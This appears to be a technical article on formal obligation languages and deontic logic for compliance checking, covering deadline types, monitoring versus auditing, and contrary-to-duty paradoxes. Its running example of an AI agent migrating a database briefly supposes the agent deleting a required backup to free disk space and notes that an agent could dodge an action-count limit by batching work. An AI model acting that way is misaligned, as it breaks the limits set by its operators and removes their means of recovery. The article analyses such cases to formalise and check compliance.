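# Formal languages for obligations, deadlines and reparations in compliance checking

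## Obligation languages and compliance checking

An obligation language is a formal notation for stating what a party must, must not and may do, together with a rule for working out, from a record of events, which of these requirements apply at a given moment and whether the party has met them. People normally write such requirements in prose, in contracts, statutes, industry codes and internal policies. Logicians and computer scientists developed obligation languages so that a program could compare the requirements with what an organisation or a piece of software actually does. This comparison is called compliance checking. *The Journey to Business Process Compliance* (Governatori and Sadiq, 2009) treats compliance as a relationship between two sets of specifications, one for carrying out a business process and the other for regulating the business. In this literature, a business process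 is an ordered set of tasks that serves an organisation's goal, such as handling a customer's complaint.

### Norms, obligations and traces

The basic unit is the norm, a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something under stated conditions. *On compliance of business processes with business contracts* (Governatori, Milosevic and colleagues, 2007) uses a sample contract between an internet service provider and a customer. One clause requires the provider to make services available within one day of receiving a purchase order. The paper splits such a norm into a subject (the provider), a modality (obligation, as opposed to permission or prohibition), a constraint on behaviour (services available within a day) and a trigger, which is the event or condition that brings the norm into force (receipt of the order). Many clauses also have a beneficiary, here the customer, though the reader often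 has to infer who that is.

An obligation binds its subject to an act, a situation or a course of action, and failing to bring it about is a violation. With a prohibition, the violation lies in bringing the thing about. A permission holds when there is no obligation or prohibition to the contrary. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, takes these definitions from the working group behind LegalRuleML, a standard format for legal rules. With O for "it is obligatory that", F for "it is forbidden that", P for "it is permitted that" and ¬ for "not", the usual scheme is:

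- F p = O ¬p (to forbid p is to oblige its opposite)
- P p = ¬O ¬p (p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme back at least to Ockham, though it has never been beyond dispute. The scheme is useful for compliance checking because a program that can handle obligations can also handle prohibitions. Permissions play a smaller part because nobody can violate them, so they matter only through their effect on other norms. Governatori gives the example of a restaurant that is permitted to sell alcohol and therefore has to display its licence.

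The other half of the comparison is the trace, the ordered record of events and states in one run of a process or agent. Suppose a process starts with task A and continues with either C, or B followed by D and E in either order. It has three possible traces: A, C; A, B, D, E; and A, B, E, D. A list of tasks is not enough to check most norms. A clause about services being available, for example, concerns the condition of the world after a task. Governatori therefore attaches to each step a set of statements that hold once it is complete. He writes State(t, n) for the set attached to step n of trace t, and Force(t, n) for the obligations in force at that step.

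Compliance checking compares the states of a trace with the obligations in force. In the simplest case, an obligation o is in force at a single step n, and the trace violates it exactly when o is missing from State(t, n). Most obligations last longer. In the version of the theory set out in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020), an obligation comes into force when a state of the trace satisfies its trigger, and ceases to be in force when a later state satisfies its deadline. What counts as a violation in between depends on the kind of obligation, since some must be fulfilled once before the deadline and others must be observed continuously until then.

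The provider needs to satisfy its clause only once. When the order arrives, the obligation to make the services available enters the set of obligations in force. If the services are available the next morning, the obligation is discharged, meaning that it ends because the provider has done what it required. If the day allowed runs out before the services are available, the trace contains a violation.

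### Why a norm is not an ordinary constraint

Many rules in programming are constraints that the system cannot break. A database column for dates rejects any entry that is not a date, so the designer need not decide what to do about a wrong entry. A human duty written in the same form causes problems when someone breaks it. Suppose a library system's specification includes, as a fact, that every borrower returns every book within three weeks. The first late book makes the record contradict the specification. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the system can draw no useful conclusion about the borrower, the book or the fine. If the rule is instead that borrowers *ought* to return books within three weeks, a late book creates no contradiction, and the program can derive that a violation has occurred and continue reasoning.

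McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, give the library rule as an example of a "soft" integrity constraint, one that a database should satisfy but might not. Jones and Sergot (1995) also use library regulations, those of Imperial College, as their test case in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*. They argue that a designer needs to take some form of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, seriously as soon as the designer has to make explicit the difference between what ought to be the case and what is the case.

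Deontic logic builds this difference into its foundations. In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is true. Deontic logicians drop the corresponding principle, that whatever is obligatory happens, because obligations can be violated. In the standard account, each possible world has a set of ideal alternatives, in which everyone does as the norms of that world require. Something is obligatory in a world if it holds in all of that world's ideal alternatives. The actual world need not be one of its own ideal alternatives.

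Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger reached much the same logic in a different way, using a constant v that stands for "a violation of the norms has occurred". On their reading, p is obligatory if, necessarily, v is true whenever p is false. This gives a fairly exact sense to the idea that a breach leaves a run worse off, because the run enters a state where v is true. That state is still possible, and further duties may apply in it.

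Governatori notes that a business process can continue after a violation, and that a contract often provides for an act that makes up for the breach.

Designers have some choice over whether a rule should be a hard constraint or a norm. McNamara and Prakken observe that physically enforcing the rules is often best for access to computer files, but that where users resent rigid control, detecting bad behaviour may be better than preventing it. This choice exists mainly for prohibitions, because an access control system can refuse a forbidden write but cannot make someone submit an overdue report. Duties to act therefore usually need to be treated as norms, and the common tools offer little help with them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that Rego and Cedar, two languages for writing access policies, have no construct for obligations.

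### Checking before, during and after a run

The definitions require only a trace. In *A Short Introduction to the Regorous Compliance by Design Methodology*, Governatori remarks that a trace can be any sequence of relevant events, each with a description of the state attached, and that the same check therefore works at design time, at run time and in an audit. The three uses differ in where the trace comes from.

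A design-time check generates the traces that the process model allows, using abstract data in place of real data, and looks for violations in each. The organisation can then repair the process before anyone breaks a rule. If a workflow system carries out the model faithfully, every run will comply, and Governatori suggests that monitoring and auditing may then become unnecessary. However, Klessascheck and Pufahl (2025), in *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring*, note that real runs can depart from the model, and that relying on a process's design for compliance leaves staff little freedom, since any deviation may be a breach.

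Monitoring checks a run while it is under way. The trace is incomplete, so some obligations have no verdict yet. For example, if an order has come in and the day has not passed, the provider may have neither met nor violated the obligation. After each event, a monitor can determine which obligations are in force and report any violations so far. Ly, Maggi and colleagues (2015) describe monitors that track many cases at once and are meant to predict violations as well as detect them. A good prediction is more useful than a prompt report because it leaves time to act.

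In an audit, the auditor or a program replays the finished log one case at a time and applies the same definitions to it. By then a missed deadline is certain but can no longer be prevented. Auditing has the advantage of needing little preparation. Where an organisation has no process model but its systems log events and messages, Governatori treats the logged events as tasks and checks them.

Monitors and auditors both depend on the quality of the record of events, which the formal definitions assume is reliable. Neal, Cole and colleagues, in *Identifying requirements for Business Contract Language*, studied this problem in systems that monitor contracts between companies. Clocks on different machines never agree perfectly. Sending every event to one central clock avoids this, but events can then be delayed or reordered in transit, which is often worse. A monitor therefore cannot reliably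 determine whether an event occurred just before or just after its deadline, so they conclude that the parties need to agree on a timing tolerance in advance. Trust is also a problem, because a monitor that acts for one party may overlook violations that benefit that party.

Formal research has mostly concerned design-time checking. López and Hildebrandt (2024), in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, selected 46 studies from 5,018 search results and found that most dealt with the design of processes and only a small share with running or finished ones. Their search ended in September 2017, so the balance may have shifted since. This focus on design makes the languages harder to apply to AI agents. An agent that chooses its own steps does not usually come with a model of every path it might take, so checking its compliance has to rely more on monitoring and auditing.

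### From deontic logic to process compliance

Philosophers compared obligation with necessity as early as the tenth century in the Islamic world and before the fourteenth in Europe, but the first attempt at a symbolic logic of obligation was Ernst Mally's in 1926, and it was Georg Henrik von Wright's papers of 1951 that established deontic logic as a field. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues published parts of the British Nationality Act as a program in the logic language Prolog, which López and Hildebrandt treat as the starting point for formal work on legal compliance. At about the same time, other computer scientists began using deontic logic to specify how computer systems ought to behave. In 2003 Neal and colleagues compared two prototype monitors for contracts between companies, one from Australia and one from the University of Kent, and used the comparison to derive requirements for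 a Business Contract Language. Governatori and Milosevic then gave that language a formal account of what happens after a breach, using a logic of obligations that take effect when other obligations have been violated. By 2007 researchers were asking whether a company's internal processes were consistent with its contracts, and Governatori and Sadiq soon extended the question to legislation, industry standards and the company's own policies. This work led to the Process Compliance Logic (PCL) of Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, which is among the most fully developed languages of its kind. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 with heavier penalties than earlier data protection rules, gave companies a stronger reason to care about compliance checking.

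### A running example: migrating a database

The notions are easier to test on a case small enough to hold in the head. An AI agent has the task of moving a company's customer database to a new system, under five clauses:

1. The agent must keep a restorable backup until the result of the migration has passed verification.
2. The agent must finish the migration and report on it within 60 minutes of starting.
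3. If it fails to do so, it must roll the database back to its earlier state within 10 more minutes.
4. If it fails to do that, it must page the on-call engineer at once and write nothing further.
5. The engineer may extend the deadline or waive the report.

The agent is the subject of the first four clauses. The start of the work triggers clause 2 and presumably clause 1, although clause 1 doesn't state a trigger and a formal version would have to. Clauses 3 and 4 each come into force only after a violation. Clause 5 lets another party change the agent's obligations but places no duty on the agent itself.

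Suppose the agent starts at 14:00, finishes at 14:48 and reports at 14:50, and a colleague of the engineer verifies the result at 15:20. The report discharges clause 2. The backup may be deleted after 15:20, and the trace contains no violation.

In a second run, the agent is still copying tables at 15:00. This violates clause 2 and brings clause 3 into force, with a deadline of 15:10. The agent meets that deadline by restoring the old database at 15:07. An auditor would find one violation and one later duty performed, and would need a further definition to decide whether such a run is compliant. The auditor would also have to decide how to treat clause 1, because an undone migration leaves no result to verify, unless the restored database counts as one.

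In a third run, the agent deletes the backup at 14:30 to free disk space, then finishes and reports on time. The company loses nothing, but the trace violates clause 1, and no other clause provides for that breach. If the copying had overrun, the agent could not have performed the rollback that clause 3 requires, because the backup was gone.

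## Deadlines and the kinds of obligation they create

A deadline can set the time by which a duty must be fulfilled, or the time until which it must be met continuously. A customer who has to pay an invoice within 30 days needs to pay only once, on any of those days, and failure becomes certain only when the deadline passes. A customer who has to keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account has to comply on every one of them and can be in breach on the second day. Here the deadline is when the duty ends. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) uses both examples and sorts deadline clauses by what they require before the deadline and what remains of them afterwards.

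### Achievement, maintenance and punctual obligations

Let p be what an obligation requires, s the step of the trace at which the obligation comes into force, and d the step at which its deadline falls. As before, State(t, k) is the set of statements that hold after step k of trace t. Governatori distinguishes three kinds of obligation, each with its own violation condition:

- An achievement obligation requires the party to bring p about at least once before the deadline. The trace violates it if p is missing from State(t, k) at every step k from s to d.
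- A maintenance obligation requires the party to keep p true at every moment until the deadline. The trace violates it if p is missing from State(t, k) at any step k from s to d.
- A punctual obligation applies to a single moment or a single task, so s and d are the same step. The trace violates it if p is missing from State(t, s).

The conditions for achievement and maintenance obligations differ only in the words "every" and "any", but this difference determines when a monitor can give a verdict. With an achievement obligation, the monitor can report success as soon as p occurs but has to wait until the deadline d to report a violation. With a maintenance obligation, it can report a violation at the first step where p is missing but has to wait until d to report success. With a punctual obligation, it can report either success or violation at s. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) suggests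 the linear temporal logic operators "eventually" for achievement and "always" for maintenance.

Governatori takes his examples from a consumer code for telecommunications companies. A company that must acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days has an achievement obligation. If it must immediately acknowledge a complaint made by telephone, the obligation is punctual. "Immediately" here means "in the same step", and how much time that allows depends on how finely the process model divides the work. Maintenance obligations often implement prohibitions, because a party that must not do something has to refrain at every step.

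Some clauses with a deadline place no obligation on the person they seem to address. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a customer who may return a product within 30 days of delivery. A customer who keeps the product violates nothing, even though people often say that the customer "must" return it by then. Only the seller has a duty, which is to accept returns until day 30. Similarly, a traveller who "must" catch the last train to Rome at 22:05 has no duty to travel. Encoding the returns clause as an achievement obligation on the customer will make a compliance checker report a violation whenever a customer keeps the product.

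### Acting too early or too late

These conditions do not specify whether an act counts if the party does it before s, or whether the party still owes it after d. Process Compliance Logic (PCL) specifies both separately for each achievement obligation.

A preemptive obligation is an achievement obligation that the party can meet by acting before it comes into force. In PCL's example, a customer pays by mistake before the invoice arrives. The invoice brings the obligation to pay into force, but the customer doesn't have to pay again. An obligation is non-preemptive if earlier acts don't count. For example, an executor has to notify the beneficiaries of an estate within a set time after the court admits the will, and has to notify them again if the first notice went out before that. Formally, a trace violates a preemptive obligation to achieve p by deadline d if p is missing at every step from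 the beginning of the trace to d. It violates a non-preemptive one if p is missing at every step from s, when the obligation comes into force, to d.

This distinction can disappear depending on how p is worded. If p is the condition "the beneficiaries have received notice", it remains true once it becomes true, so it still holds at step s and the early notice satisfies even the non-preemptive test. The intended result requires p to be the event "the executor sends notice", which is true only at the step where it happens.

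Recurring duties cause a related problem. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, criticise a scheme that records an obligation only as an action and a deadline. Under that scheme, the record of an act that discharged one obligation can also discharge later ones unless the system deletes it. For example, a report filed in March would also satisfy the duty to report in April. Akinkunmi and Babalola instead tie each obligation to the norm that produced it, the situation that triggered it and a time constraint relative to that situation. In one example, a robot must start sweeping no later than five minutes after snow stops falling. This approach also lets the program identify which norm the robot violated and on which occasion.

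An achievement obligation is persistent if it stays in force after its deadline has been missed. The usual example is an unpaid invoice, since the customer still owes the money after the due date. Governatori and colleagues point out that an obligation to deliver a wedding cake is not persistent, because the guests have no use for the cake after the wedding. The PCL literature also gives the example of a paper review that is due before authors are notified of the decision. A review that arrives after notification can no longer affect the decision, so the natural reading is that this obligation also ends at its deadline.

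Persistence changes which obligations are in force between day 31 and day 40, and so what the customer should do next, but it does not change what counts as a violation. A customer who pays on day 40 discharges the persistent obligation but has still violated it. The text of a clause seldom makes clear whether an obligation persists. Governatori and colleagues attribute the difference to conventions about the goal behind the deadline, so whoever formalises the clause has to find out what the deadline is for.

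The two distinctions give four kinds of achievement obligation. With punctual and maintenance obligations, this makes the six obligation operators of PCL.

| Obligation | A violation occurs if p is missing at | Does an act before s count? | In force after a missed deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | step s | No | No |
| Maintenance | any step from s to d | No | No |
| Achievement, preemptive, persistent | every step up to d | Yes | Yes, until performance |
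| Achievement, preemptive, non-persistent | every step up to d | Yes | No |
| Achievement, non-preemptive, persistent | every step from s to d | No | Yes, until performance |
| Achievement, non-preemptive, non-persistent | every step from s to d | No | No |

The terms vary between papers. Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn classify obligations similarly in *Normative Requirements for Regulatory Compliance* (2016), but they use "perdurant" for an obligation that remains in force after being violated and "persistent" for any obligation that lasts longer than a moment.

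### Events and clock times

A program can check the deadline "before the wedding" from the order of events alone, but it needs a timestamp on each event to check the deadline "within 30 days".

*Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) treats a deadline as a condition, δ, that becomes true at some point. It defines the obligation to meet a condition ρ before δ using a logic of branching time, in which each moment has many possible futures. The obligation holds at a moment if, in every future from that moment, a violation occurs whenever δ becomes true and ρ has not yet been true. The breach therefore occurs when the deadline arrives, however long that takes.

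Broersen and colleagues discuss an odd consequence of this definition. If ρ will happen before δ on every future, the condition for a violation never arises, so the agent counts as obliged to bring ρ about. For example, someone who is certain to eat lunch before dinner counts as obliged to eat lunch before dinner. They trace the problem to defining the obligation only by how it can be violated, and suggest that the definition should also include conditions for fulfilling it.

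Governatori and colleagues had a different complaint about logics of this type, which is that they do not cover what happens after the deadline. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) repeat the point in *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, a companion paper. In their own logic, time is a finite sequence of numbered instants, and each statement carries the instant or interval at which it holds. Most of the rules are defeasible, meaning that a conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. A deadline clause becomes a small group of rules. For the invoice, with time in days, these are in simplified notation:

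- invoice at t ⇒ OBL pay from t onwards
- OBL pay at t, and pay at t ⤳ no OBL pay from t + 1
- invoice at t, and OBL pay at t + 31 ⇒ violation at t + 31

OBL stands for "it is obligatory to", and the wavy arrow marks a rule that can only block a conclusion. If the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer pays on day 20, the obligation holds from day 0 through day 20. There is no obligation to pay on day 31, so the violation rule does not apply. If the customer does not pay, the program derives a violation on day 31 and the obligation continues. To make the obligation non-persistent, the drafter ends the interval in the opening rule at the deadline.

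The deadline in these rules can be a count of days or an event, as in "I must finish work before dinner", where the time of dinner isn't known in advance. Either way, the rules represent it as a numbered instant. Governatori and colleagues combine four features of a clause: whether it obliges or permits, whether it concerns achievement or maintenance, whether it carries a sanction, and whether it persists after the deadline. They find that nine of the 16 combinations make sense and provide rule templates for each. They exclude, for example, a maintenance obligation that persists after its deadline, because the deadline is by definition the point where the obligation stops.

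A rule that ends an obligation at t + 1 assumes that time comes in numbered instants, but real time does not. In dense time there is another moment between any two, so there is no "next instant" and the rule needs a different form. Dignum and Kuiper (1998), in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, found that the discrete-time framework and definitions could not solve the problems that dense time introduces, and they built a new framework. Most compliance checkers avoid the issue by using timestamps of fixed precision.

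In *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star*, Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues (2025) give each obligation a start time and a deadline on the clock, and compute its state at any chosen time from a database of timestamped events. An obligation may be active, fulfilled, not yet satisfied, violated or expired, and these states can overlap. In their main example, a doctor must sign a patient's diagnostic report within 12 hours of discharge. If the patient leaves at 10:30 and the doctor signs at 12:30, a check after 22:30 classifies the obligation as both fulfilled and expired. Either the start time or the deadline may be missing. For instance, a patient's obligation to sign a discharge form before the end of a stay has no start time, so a signature at any earlier point counts, as it would for a preemptive obligation.

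*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) combines time and obligation with an operator for "the agent sees to it that", so it can distinguish an outcome that the agent's choice ensures from one that merely happens. Rong and Ding express a fixed deadline by repeating the "next moment" operator, X, so XXXp means that p holds three steps from now. They also cover obligations that recur until an event, such as a borrower's duty to pay interest every year until repaying the principal. They prove that the logic is decidable, which means a program can always determine whether a formula is valid.

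In both of these systems, obligations come from rules or from the model, whereas *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) covers obligations that an agent creates by its own actions. For example, an agent that unlocks a door at time 30 becomes obliged to lock it. Locking it at time 40 ends that obligation and creates another, to notify a manager, which the agent discharges at time 50. The main theorem is that such an obligation remains in force until an action ends it. The actions have clock times but the obligations have no deadlines, so an agent that leaves the door unlocked for a week is still obliged to lock it but has not violated the obligation.

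### Three hard cases

Suppose a couple order a wedding cake, with the wedding as the delivery deadline, and then call off the wedding. Nobody delivers the cake. Under the definition of Broersen and colleagues, there is no violation, because a violation occurs only if the deadline arrives. The rules of Governatori and colleagues also produce no violation, but for a different reason. Their template for a non-persistent obligation includes the time of the wedding among its conditions, so without a wedding the program never derives an obligation to deliver.

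*Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) leads to the opposite result. Under its definition, a trace satisfies an achievement obligation if, for every state that meets the trigger, the requirement is met in that state or a later one, with no deadline state before the requirement is met. If the trace ends without a cake, the requirement is never met, so the baker is in breach.

No single convention suits every clause. Excusing the baker seems right, but if a breach requires the deadline event to occur, a contractor who must repair a fault before the next inspection can avoid a breach by persuading the inspector not to come. A drafter can close this gap by adding a fixed date, as in "before the next inspection, and in any case by 1 June". An obligation with no deadline is weaker still. In Akaichi and colleagues' hospital example, a doctor must share a treatment plan after the laboratory results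 are ready. The clause sets no deadline for sharing it, so under their definitions the doctor never violates it, however long the patient waits.

The choice of template matters even more for maintenance obligations. The template of Governatori and colleagues also puts the time of the deadline among the conditions of the opening rule. This works for a bank balance, where the deadline of day 30 is known on day 0. If the deadline is an unscheduled event, the program cannot derive the obligation until the event has happened, which is too late for a monitor. For non-persistent obligations, Governatori and colleagues mention leaving the obligation open-ended and using a separate rule to end it when the deadline arrives, which would also work here.

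Performance can also become impossible before the deadline. Suppose the baker drops the cake on the morning of the wedding and has no time to bake another. Under the condition for achievement obligations, the obligation stays in force and unmet, and the trace contains no violation until the wedding. With a branching-time logic, a program can already determine in the morning that every future in which the wedding takes place contains a violation.

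Rong and Ding's logic excludes impossible duties, as two of its axioms show. If p is false whatever anyone does, then the agent ought to see to it that p is false, and an agent with that obligation cannot also be obliged to see to it that p. So once the cake is on the floor, the baker no longer has a duty to deliver it, and any breach must lie in an earlier choice. If at breakfast the baker ought to have seen to it that the cake would arrive, then every choice that ruled out delivery was forbidden at breakfast. Dating the breach to the act that caused it is attractive, but an obligation to bring about a later result holds only if the permitted choices guarantee that result, so even a chance of fire at the bakery would prevent the obligation from holding. Drafters often deal with impossibility by adding a maintenance obligation to preserve the means of performance.

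The definitions differ on whether performance exactly at the deadline is on time. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* accepts an act in the same state as the deadline, and Akaichi and colleagues accept an execution time equal to it. In the general template of Governatori and colleagues, an act ends the obligation only from the next instant, so an obligation performed at the deadline is still in force then and the program derives a violation. Their invoice rule avoids this by testing on day 31, the first day that is too late.

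Akaichi and colleagues' definition and their algorithm give different results when an act is truly late. Suppose the doctor must sign by 22:30 but signs at 22:40. At 22:35, the obligation is violated under both. The definition counts an obligation as violated only if the record contains no signature at all, so at 22:45 the obligation is neither violated nor fulfilled, and an auditor who checked the next morning would find no breach. The algorithm compares the time of the signature with the deadline, so it continues to report a violation. The algorithm's result is better, because acting late should affect what the party still owes, not whether the act counts as late.

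### The database clauses

Clause 1 of the database example, on keeping a backup, is a maintenance obligation:

- requirement: a restorable backup exists
- trigger: the agent's first write to either database
- deadline: the result passes verification
- violation: the backup is missing at any step from the trigger to the deadline

Using the first write as the trigger gives the agent time to make the backup, while still requiring the backup to exist before a write can do any damage. The start of the task is a more obvious trigger, but if the agent's first job is to make the backup, every run would begin with a violation because no backup would exist yet.

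A monitor can report the violation immediately in the run where the agent deletes the backup at 14:30. In the run where the agent rolls the database back at 15:07, verification never takes place, so the obligation lasts until the end of the trace and the agent is never allowed to delete the backup. To avoid this, the company has to add a second deadline event, such as a successful check of the restored database. The template that needs the time of the deadline in advance would be a poor choice here, because it would produce no obligation in the run where the migration failed.

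Clause 2 is an achievement obligation to finish the migration and report on it within 60 minutes of starting. It is non-preemptive, since a report from an earlier migration should not count. The migration part is best read as non-persistent, because Clause 3 requires a rollback once the hour has passed, and an agent with a persistent obligation would have to complete the migration and undo it at the same time. If the company still wants a late report, the report needs its own persistent obligation.

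The requirement takes some care to write. If it is simply "the migration is finished and a report exists", an agent could send its report at 14:20, finish at 14:48 and comply. Let "done" therefore mean that the agent sends a report on a migration it has already finished. With time in minutes, and in the style of the invoice rules, clause 2 becomes:

- start at t ⇒ OBL done from t to t + 61
- OBL done at t, and done at t ⤳ no OBL done from t + 1
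- start at t, and OBL done at t + 61 ⇒ violation at t + 61

If an agent starts at 14:00 and must report within an hour, a report at 14:50 ends the obligation from 14:51. A report at exactly 15:00 is on time, and one at 15:01 is a breach. The program dates the violation to 15:01, although the deadline was 15:00. If the ten minutes for the rollback run from the violation instead of the deadline, the agent gets an extra minute because the program counts in whole minutes. Counting in seconds makes the difference negligible.

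These rules assume that something happens at minute 61. A log of the agent's actions may have no entry between 14:58 and 15:07. An auditor can still compare the timestamps afterwards, but a monitor needs a timer that runs while the agent does nothing. *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this mechanism for a temporal logic with numerical time bounds. For each open requirement, the checking program stores how long it has been open and how long remains, and updates both figures as time passes between events. (The paper calls these stored items "obligations", but they are bookkeeping entries and not norms.)

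If clause 2 instead allowed 60 agent actions, the monitor would not need a clock. The deadline would be the sixtieth action after the start. A logic such as Rong and Ding's can express this by repeating "next", provided that each step is one action. The verdict would no longer depend on whether two machines' clocks agree or on how busy the server was.

However, the clause would then limit the number of actions instead of the elapsed time. An agent that waits three hours for a locked table has used one action and is well within its allowance, but the company's customers have had no database for three hours. If the agent crashes after its fortieth action, the deadline never arrives, so no violation occurs under a definition that requires the deadline event. The rollback would not become due either, because clause 3 depends on that violation.

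The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an action. An agent that copies 200 tables with a single script may use one action, while an agent that copies and checks them one at a time may use 400. A limit on actions would therefore penalise the more careful agent, and any agent could avoid it by putting more work into each call. Counting actions makes more sense where the action itself is the risk, such as writing to a live database, but a clause that limits downtime needs the 60-minute limit.

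## Obligations that arise from a breach

Clauses 3 and 4 of the database example impose contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when the agent has violated another obligation. For example, a library may require a borrower who returns a book late to pay a fine. Some contrary-to-duty obligations are reparations, meaning that performing them makes up for the breach. Others are not, such as an employee's obligation to report breaking a safety rule, because reporting the breach does not make up for it.

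Most people follow such clauses easily, but in the simplest logic of obligation they lead to a contradiction.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds the operator O, "it is obligatory that", to ordinary propositional logic. It has two axioms and one rule of its own:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), so O distributes over implication
- ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), so obligations never contradict each other
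- if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem

It follows that if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq. For example, someone who ought to post a letter today ought to post it.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in a four-page article in the journal *Analysis*, which Ostalé (2015) dates to December 1963. His example has four sentences. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the most literal translation gives the first four lines below, and the rest follow:

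1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g
5. Ot (from lines 1 and 2, because O distributes over implication)
6. O¬t (from lines 3 and 4)
7. Ot ∧ O¬t (from lines 5 and 6), which contradicts the second axiom

The English sentences seem consistent, so the contradiction probably comes from the translation. It puts O in front of the whole conditional in line 2 but inside the conditional in line 3. Giving both conditionals the same form removes the contradiction but causes another problem.

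If line 2 becomes g → Ot, line 5 no longer follows, because Jones does not go. But in propositional logic a conditional with a false condition is always true, so line 4 alone implies the new line 2. Line 4 also implies g → O¬t, that Jones ought *not* to tell them if he goes. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t) instead, line 6 no longer follows, but line 1 implies the new line 3, since every conditional that starts "if he does not go" is true in any world where Jones goes. For the same reason, line 1 implies O(¬g → t). A penalty clause written in this form adds nothing to a contract, because the primary duty already implies both the clause and its opposite.

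Another quick repair is to drop the axiom against contradictory obligations. Daniel Rönnedal's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives several reasons against this. Jones would still have two incompatible duties, which the story does not suggest. From any such pair, the remaining rules imply that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. Another problem is the "pragmatic oddity". If you break a promise and therefore ought to apologise, SDL combines the two duties into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

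### Conditional obligation

Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, argue that standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot adequately represent contrary-to-duty obligations because it classifies possible worlds only as ideal or not ideal. SDL therefore cannot express that some non-ideal worlds are better than others. A contrary-to-duty obligation depends on this ranking because it describes the best a party can do after a breach.

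Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 developed logics that rank possible worlds and use a two-place, or dyadic, operator. O(q/p), "given p, it ought to be that q", is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An ordinary obligation holds in all the best worlds overall. In Chisholm's story, Jones goes to his neighbours and tells them he is coming in the best worlds, but he does not tell them in the best of the worlds where he stays at home. The sentences in the story are therefore consistent, and neither conditional follows from the other sentences.

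The drawback is that a conditional obligation no longer yields an unconditional one when its condition is met. From O(¬t/¬g) and the fact that Jones does not go, nothing follows about what he ought to do. This is awkward for a compliance checker, which has to work out what a party owes after a breach. The logician Job van Eck described the difficulty as a dilemma. It is hard to take a conditional obligation seriously if it can never lead to an unconditional one, but always allowing that inference brings back the contradiction. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, Loewer and Belzer observe that logicians had proposed two different conditional operators to deal with Chisholm's case, and argue that each captures only part of how "ought" works.

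Prakken and Sergot allow the step from a conditional obligation to an actual one only when the condition is settled, meaning that nothing anyone does can now change it. A person's decision to put up a fence, however firm, does not settle that there will be one, so that person still has a duty not to have a fence.

In José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic, a fact can also be fixed by what the people concerned have decided to do, and derived obligations are either ideal or actual. If you have decided to break a promise but could still keep it, you ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise. Rönnedal objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which of the two obligations should guide your action.

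*Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (Libal and Pascucci, 2018) uses a simpler logic with a similar distinction, and tests it on the travel rules of the public transport company in Porto. Passengers should ideally have a ticket ready before boarding. Those who do must validate it immediately after boarding, and those who don't must buy one immediately, with the exact money. For a passenger without a ticket, the program derives duties to buy one and to pay the exact amount, but not an actual duty to have had a ticket ready. This may suit a bus company that sells tickets on board, but it would be a poor model for one that fines people who board without a ticket.

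Carmo and Jones's logic also had a technical fault. Kjos-Hanssen (2017), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proved that three of its conditions together produce absurd duties. Let A be obligatory and let B be any unrelated statement:

1. A is still obligatory in the narrower context "A or not B", because that context leaves A possible.
2. Another condition turns this into an obligation in the original context, that A or B be true.
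3. That obligation carries over to the context where A is false, because B could still be true there.
4. Where A is false, "A or B" can be true only if B is true, so B is obligatory.

A company that failed to file its accounts would therefore have a duty to repaint its offices. Kjos-Hanssen suggests that the conditions belong to two different conceptions of obligation and proposes weaker versions of them. Carmo and Jones published a revision of their logic in 2022.

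The Hansson and Lewis logics, by contrast, are too permissive. Prakken and Sergot give the example of a holiday cottage with three rules and no exceptions: there must be no dog, there must be no warning sign, and if there is a dog there must be a warning sign. On a natural reading these rules clash, because an owner who breaks the rule about dogs should still respect the rule against signs. The ranking of worlds allows all three rules together, because the best worlds have neither dog nor sign and the best worlds with a dog may have a sign. A drafter who relied on such a logic would therefore miss the clash. Prakken and Sergot tried to add the requirement that second-best worlds stay as close as possible to the ideal, but concluded that the standard methods for building such logics could not supply it.

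### Dating the obligations

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to attach times to obligations. Suppose that on Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and that you will see the friend on Saturday either way. In a logic of branching time, some of the futures still open at each moment count as ideal, and you ought to do what you do in all of them. In all the futures that are ideal on Monday, you keep the promise and have nothing to apologise for, so on Monday it holds that you ought not to apologise on Saturday. Breaking the promise on Friday closes those futures. You apologise in the best ones that remain, so you now ought to apologise on Saturday. The two obligations have opposite contents but hold at different times, so they do not contradict each other.

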